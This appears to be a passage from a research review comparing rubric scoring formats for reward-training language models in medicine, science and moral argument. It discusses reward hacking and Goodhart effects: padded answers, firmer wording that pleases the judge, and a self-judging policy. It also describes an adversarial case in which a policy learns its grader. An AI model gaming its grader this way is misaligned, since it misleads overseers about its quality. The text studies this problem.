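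Two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine, as rubric-free judges had in earlier work, but they disagreed sharply about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the additive model's science answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90 percent of the pairs that it decided consistently. The additive model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently valued these qualities differently. Readers might disagree in the same way about a moral argument that surveys 20 considerations.

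### More coverage at the price of length

Developers of a 31-billion-parameter medical model also compared additive and whole-list scoring. After 200 training steps, they tested both versions of the model on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional, which has 525 written by physicians. Another model graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics.

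| Measure | Additive | Whole-list |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive training criteria met | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Additive scoring did better on both raw scores but worse after the adjustment for length, because its answers became about twice as long. This fits the idea that a sum keeps rising with each further criterion met, even after an overall rating has stopped rising.

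The adjustment subtracts 7.84 points on HealthBench Hard and 2.94 on HealthBench Professional for every thousand characters beyond 2,000. The scores therefore imply average lengths on HealthBench Hard of about 8,700 characters for additive scoring and 4,400 for whole-list scoring. At those lengths, the two formats would tie if the penalty were about 1.3 points per thousand characters. The actual penalty on HealthBench Hard is about six times as high, which is why the gap is so large.

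Even a much smaller length penalty would favor whole-list scoring, but the comparison doesn't show how much the extra text harmed readers. A length penalty applies equally to useful paragraphs and padding, so it would penalize a moral argument that works through a serious objection more than one that merely mentions it.

### Why a test on fixed answers can miss the difference

Changing how a rubric combines its verdicts had little effect in one experiment where judges only compared finished answers. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the individual verdicts fixed while trying four ways of weighting and combining them. Accuracy in picking the better of two answers ranged from 72.2 to 73.2 percent with one judge and from 71.3 to 73.3 percent with another. The largest change from the basic weighted sum was 1.67 points.

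All four methods in the test gave credit for separate criteria, and none scored the list as a whole. Such a test could also make a format look unimportant even if it made a large difference in training. Suppose 2 percent of a policy's answers resemble Answer B and the rest resemble Answer A. Only about 4 percent of random pairs would contain one of each. A grader that gets all of these pairs wrong would be about 4 percentage points less accurate than an otherwise identical grader that gets them right.

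In training, the rare answers matter much more. With 16 answers to a prompt, about 28 percent of groups contain at least one like B. If the grader scores B higher, the update makes such answers more likely. If each update raises their odds by 5 percent, they would make up half of the policy's output after about 80 updates, even though the two graders looked almost equally accurate at the start.

A test without training can still be useful if it includes the kinds of answers that training would favor. The editing test added names and removed key advice, and additive scoring stood out for giving credit for the names. The test was less useful for predicting differences among the other formats. Grouped criteria gave no credit for naming an item, but training with them didn't produce the most appropriate answers, at least according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

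Errors in judging each criterion may also matter more than the formula that combines the judgments. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers so that they violated particular criteria, then asked judges to identify every violation without wrongly flagging anything else. When the judges checked each criterion without its wider context, they succeeded in 12 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the type of edit. Telling them which broader aspect of quality each criterion belonged to raised the success rate by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. A judge of moral arguments might also do better if it were told that criterion 4 tests whether the argument's verdict follows from its reasons.

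### Graders without a list

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* didn't train any model on grades from a judge without a checklist, so its results don't show that a holistic grader would do better.

Gunjal and colleagues compared scoring criteria one by one and adding up the results with scoring the whole list at once. Whole-list scoring did better overall. Training Qwen2.5-7B with it also gave a relative improvement of up to 31 percent on HealthBench over training with ratings from a judge that had no list. The researchers described fixed weighted sums as easier to control but potentially brittle.

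A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training grade | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no list | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, no list, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Whole-list rating, model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Whole-list rating, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Whole-list rating, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

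The comparison between 23.9 and 32.0 percent is the closest to moral argument, because neither grade relied on a reference answer. A rubric helped considerably, but giving the judge a reference answer and no checklist helped almost as much. Part of a rubric's value may therefore be that a weak judge learns from it what to look for.

HealthBench also gives points for meeting criteria, which favors models trained on criteria. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its leniency would have appeared to improve. GPQA Diamond avoids both problems because its questions are multiple-choice. Whole-list scoring had a relative advantage of up to 7 percent there over ratings without a list.

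In their 2025 paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues turned each user instruction into a checklist and trained a model on the combined scores. Of the methods they compared, this was the only one that improved the model on all five benchmarks. Instructions suit checklists well, because a user who asks for three paragraphs without jargon has already stated much of the rubric. But a request for a moral argument usually doesn't state what would make the argument good.

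A rubric doesn't always help when judging fixed answers. Qian and colleagues compared a judge that had no rubric with several rubric methods on six sets of answer pairs. Using a rubric written in one step from the prompt was more accurate than using none on three sets and less accurate on the other three, and both approaches averaged about 67 percent. Their most elaborate method, which tested candidate criteria on sample answers of varying quality, averaged 71 percent.

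The strength of the judge could matter too. When Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of different sizes on pairs of medical answers, rubrics made every judge more accurate, but small judges gained the most. Training with a strong judge might therefore suffer less without a rubric, although the judge might also reward persuasive mistakes that a rubric would have caught.

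## Models trained on grades of moral argument

Most of the evidence about rubric training comes from medicine and science, but three studies from 2026 rewarded models for moral reasoning. One added up scores on criteria written for each dilemma, one compared whole arguments with each other, and one graded the reasoning behind moves in a game.

### Adding up criteria for each dilemma

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the expert rubrics from *MoReBench*. Their reward was

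reward = (share of the positive weight earned) − (share of the fault weight incurred).

The formula divides the two parts separately, so a single fault can lower the score sharply. A typical rubric has about 23 criteria, two of which describe faults. If those two have equal weight, committing one lowers the score by 0.5, as much as missing half of the positive weight. The medical rubrics, by contrast, gave absence criteria less than a tenth of the weight. However, the formula penalizes padding only if a fault criterion covers it.

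GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate its verdicts. The best of five training methods raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.67 for one policy and from 0.44 to 0.69 for the other.

The trained models' answers were very similar. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poorly made dress. The researchers compared six answers, two from each of three training methods. All six described the situation, listed the pros and cons of both options and recommended the same compromise of writing an honest but constructive review and talking privately with the brand. An answer on this template about the promise to the dying friend might list the friend's trust and the patients' needs, then suggest keeping the promise and raising other money for the hospital.

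Zhang and colleagues also mapped high-scoring answers by meaning and found that moral answers clustered more tightly than answers to mathematics problems. They conclude that good moral reasoning naturally falls within a narrow range. But the rubric determines which answers score highly, so the clustering could also mean that the criteria reward answers that survey the issue in one particular way. Such answers may still give good advice, but the study reports no human ratings of the trained models' arguments, so the higher scores don't show whether the arguments improved.

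### A model that judges its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to exclude such compromises from the start. They used a language model to extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and translate them into logical statements. A solver then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfill either duty but not both. The policy, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, argued each dilemma from five moral theories in turn. One round of training went as follows:

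1. The policy writes eight arguments about the same dilemma from the same theory.
2. Acting as the judge, the policy compares all 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.
3. For each comparison, the judge considers the fifteen dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues and returns four verdicts, on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affects the reward.
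4. If the judge's preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
5. The system estimates each argument's strength from these results and subtracts a penalty if the argument is longer than the others in its group.

This is a form of whole-list scoring, although the list is the same for every dilemma. The policy itself is the judge, so the judge changes during training. A larger Gemma model extracted the dilemmas and later checked the results, but was not used in training.

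A tournament compares the eight arguments only with each other, so it can't show whether all eight are better than last week's. The training record therefore can't show the usual sign of reward hacking, a score that rises while quality falls.

Before training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. For about two thirds of the pairs, it preferred the same argument whichever came first, and on those it agreed with human ratings 78.5 percent of the time. Training barely changed its accuracy on the pairs where it was consistent both before and after, but the share without a consistent preference rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. Nobody tested the judge on the policy's arguments, and no person rated them.

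### Firmer language and more pliable judgment

The policy's arguments used "must" and "should" more often on its second pass through the dilemmas than on its first. The increase was about one standard deviation, or 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for answer length. "Because" became 22 to 29 percent less common under four of the five theories. Sentences became shorter, with fewer subordinate clauses, and bullet points and bold text replaced headings and numbered lists.

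The firmer language fits causal Goodhart. Among arguments about the same dilemma, those with more words like "must" tended to win, and this feature had the strongest association with the reward. A good argument about the promise may conclude that one must keep it, but adding "must" doesn't supply a reason. However, the firmer arguments may also have been better argued, and nobody tested this by editing the wording. The decline of "because" is weak evidence of fewer reasons, since a writer can give a reason without using the word.

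Regressional Goodhart probably doesn't explain the change in style. Random errors would favor different features in different runs, but 58 of the 101 measured features changed in the same direction in all three training runs.

The reward doesn't explain every change. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words even though the length penalty had almost exactly cancelled the judge's preference for longer ones. The penalty compares each answer only with the other seven, so if all eight become 40 percent longer, none loses reward. Bullet points also became more common, although the reward slightly disfavored them. These changes could be side effects of training that don't fit any of the four mechanisms.

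The researchers then tested the policy on material it had not seen in training:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
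| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive and more consistent but no better at questioning what the user told it. Acceptance of the user's framing also rose when judged by the larger Gemma model, a much stricter judge of framing, from 54.3 to 58.6 percent. Two further training runs, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, again produced policies that were consistent but readily accepted what the user told them.

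De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. This would be causal Goodhart if the judge rewarded decisiveness as a sign of good reasoning. But the same combination can occur without optimization. Four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt reduced its verdict changes to 2.1 percent and raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0 percent.

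The training task may also have contributed. Every prompt required the policy to argue strictly within an assigned theory, so it practiced reasoning from premises it had not chosen. Training with the same judge on prompts that let the policy choose its premises would help separate the effect of the task from that of the grade.

Extremal Goodhart would predict that the arguments got better at first and worse later. The study ran these benchmarks only before and after training, so its results can't show whether that happened. They also can't show whether the policy tailored its arguments to the judge, because the policy and the judge are the same model, and the policy may have written what it would itself find convincing. The lower score on fables isn't direct evidence of worse arguments, because training rewarded arguing well and the fables test whether a model picks the right answer.

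### Grading the reasoning behind a move

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning behind each move from 0 to 4, using four dimensions: consistency with duty-based ethics, quality, whether the reasoning supported the move, and a penalty for what Singh calls gamification.

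Singh compared this reward with the game's payoff alone and with a payoff that included a moral reward for the move itself. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters. Accuracy covers 200 yes-or-no questions about ethics. The misconduct score, from 0 to 1, measures harm, deception and similar faults in the choices the model made in 30 stories. The last column shows the average rise in that score when added instructions pushed the model to disregard morality.

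| Training reward | Accuracy | Misconduct | Rise under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 78.0% | 0.048 | 0.162 |
| Payoff | 77.5% | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Payoff and moral reward for moves | 66.5% | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Payoff and grade for reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Both moral rewards made the model much more resistant to pressure, though one kind of pressure still had a considerable effect. In a larger test with 205 stories and five training runs, Singh also tried random rewards in the same 0–4 range. Pressure raised misconduct by 0.168 in the model trained on random rewards, 0.175 in the untrained model and 0.030 in a model trained on graded reasoning, so something in the content of the grades mattered.

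The loss of about 11 points in accuracy is harder to interpret. It was just as large when the reward depended only on the moves and no judge read the reasoning, so although it looks like reward hacking, it can be explained without the model exploiting the judge. In a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy instead rose from 81.0 to 83.5 percent with graded reasoning.

Singh acknowledges that nobody had validated the judge against human moral judgment. The policy could have learned to write longer answers, hedge or name ethical theories because these features raised the judge's scores, which would be causal Goodhart. It could also have drifted toward the judge's moral opinions, which the judge would score as an improvement. The random rewards don't rule out either possibility, because they only show that some moral content was necessary.

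### Why these studies can't compare the formats

Neither De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues nor Singh compared a decomposed rubric with a holistic grader on the same moral arguments. Zhang and colleagues used only additive scoring. Comparing results across the studies wouldn't make up for the lack of a direct comparison, because they used different policies, judges and tasks.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a related finding from other tasks. When completeness mattered, judges that read a detailed rubric as a whole did better than judges that checked each criterion separately, because splitting up the assessment can make it harder to notice what is missing. That finding concerns the judges' accuracy, not what a policy learns from them.

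### From medicine and science to moral argument

Without a direct comparison, we can only predict from results in other fields. Additive scoring rewards every criterion passed, whatever the subject, so training will favor shortcuts for passing criteria if they exist.

Whether an answer can meet the criteria without good reasoning depends on what they require. Zhu and Lazar cite a criterion that an answer "explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected", which a list can satisfy. Other criteria also require an explanation of how a consideration affects the argument. About 63 percent of the criteria in *MoReBench* concern identifying considerations, setting out the available actions or avoiding harmful advice. An answer could meet many of these by mentioning the right things. Another 24 percent concern how the considerations bear on each other, which should require reasoning.

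Models already know most of what they would need to mention to score well. The rubrics that four small models wrote for Zhu and Lazar covered over four fifths of the human rubrics' content, but the same models' ordinary answers scored only 54 to 58 percent. Training could therefore raise their scores substantially just by getting them to mention more of what they know. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model's rubric only had to express the same moral point as a human criterion, which is easier than meeting that criterion in full.

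The more demanding criteria seem to require something extra. Zhu and Lazar paired human criteria with similar ones written by models and checked the same answers against both. The answers met 81.4 percent of the human criteria and 89.4 percent of the models', which usually required only a single consideration. But the difference is small. In *MoReBench*'s own tests, 14 models met an average of 53 percent of the criteria about identifying considerations and 48 percent of those about logical process. Perhaps these models can explain considerations nearly as easily as they identify them, or perhaps the judge often accepts a mention as an explanation.

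The medical results are the best guide to moral rubrics whose criteria an answer can mostly meet by mentioning something. In medicine, answers earned points for naming relevant items, and additive training made them much less appropriate. The science results are a better guide to rubrics that mostly require an answer to work something out. In science, naming something earned nothing by itself, but extra material could still clutter the answer. *MoReBench* contains both kinds of criteria, so training on it might resemble medicine at first, while easy points remain, and science later.

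The results for writing are a reason to doubt both predictions. A moral argument is a short essay, and writing answers improved under every scoring format, including additive scoring. The untrained model had its lowest score in writing, so adding content may have helped it more there. The same could be true of a small model whose first moral arguments have little content. *MoReBench* provides some support for this, since experts deliberately wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality, and their rubric scores differed significantly. However, these were human essays of around 500 words, so the test provides little evidence about answers that a policy has optimized against the rubric.

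Unlike other kinds of writing, a moral argument has to support a verdict. Another vivid detail can improve a story without proving anything, but another consideration about the promise has to be weighed in reaching the verdict. If this difference matters, added material will harm moral arguments more than it harmed other writing.

The ranking of the formats may carry over more reliably than the amount of harm. Whole-list scoring produced more appropriate answers than additive scoring in all four subjects, including writing. But those experiments didn't train a policy with a holistic grader, so we can't predict from them how one would compare. The firm style that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues observed suggests that an overall verdict can have its own problems.

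### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would train copies of one policy on the same moral dilemmas, changing only the scoring format. Additive scoring, all-or-nothing groups, whole-list scoring, and a holistic grader with no list would cover the main possibilities. The same model should judge all the copies.

For the first three formats, the judge should read the full rubric in one call. Otherwise, a difference between additive and whole-list scoring might come from what the judge read rather than from how the system combined its verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows that a judge can read a whole rubric and still return a separate verdict on each criterion.

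All answers should also have the same length budget, for example 450 to 550 words. A length penalty relative to the group wouldn't be enough, because answers still grew under one in the self-judging experiment. A fixed budget prevents one format from winning or losing on length alone, but a policy could still crowd 20 considerations into 500 words.

Philosophers would then rate the arguments without knowing which format produced them. Some of the philosophers should favor keeping the promise and others breaking it, and they should be similarly divided on the other dilemmas. If ratings rise only among philosophers who share the model's verdict, the policy has probably learned to agree with the judge rather than to argue better. A different group of experts should write held-out criteria, including some that require that a stated reason support the verdict. These criteria would check the philosophers'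 overall ratings, which might favor the holistic grader because they are also holistic.

The study would take a lot of work but would be feasible. With 200 dilemmas, four trained models and the untrained one would produce 1,000 answers. If six philosophers each spent ten minutes on every answer, the rating would take about 1,000 hours in total. Two hundred independent comparisons would detect a 60–40 preference between two formats about four times in five. The researchers should train each format several times and draw the answers from different runs, so that one unusual run doesn't decide the result.

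Each of the four mechanisms would leave different evidence:

| Mechanism | Results that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Regressional | High-scoring answers lose part of their lead when an independent judge regrades them. Averaging several judgments during training removes most of the difference between formats. |
| Extremal | The philosophers' ratings rise and then fall while the training score keeps rising. A reference judge agrees that the later answers meet the criteria. |
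| Causal | A feature such as a token objection spreads during training. Adding it to other arguments raises the judge's grade but not the philosophers' ratings. |
| Adversarial | The policy earns more and more credit that the reference judge rejects. Its answers also change when it receives different information about the grader. |

Testing for the extremal pattern would require ratings from several points in training. Fifty dilemmas at three intermediate points would add 600 answers. The second result is the important one for the adversarial mechanism, because blind selection could produce the first even if the policy had no representation of its grader.

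The researchers could test the prediction about mention by writing each rubric in two versions. One version might give credit for raising an objection, for example, and the other for answering an objection that would defeat the answer's conclusion. If additive scoring does badly only with the first version, the wording of the criteria is the main problem. If it does badly with both while whole-list scoring does well, adding up the verdicts is the more likely cause. If additive training improves the arguments with both versions, the evidence from writing will have predicted the result better than the evidence from medicine.
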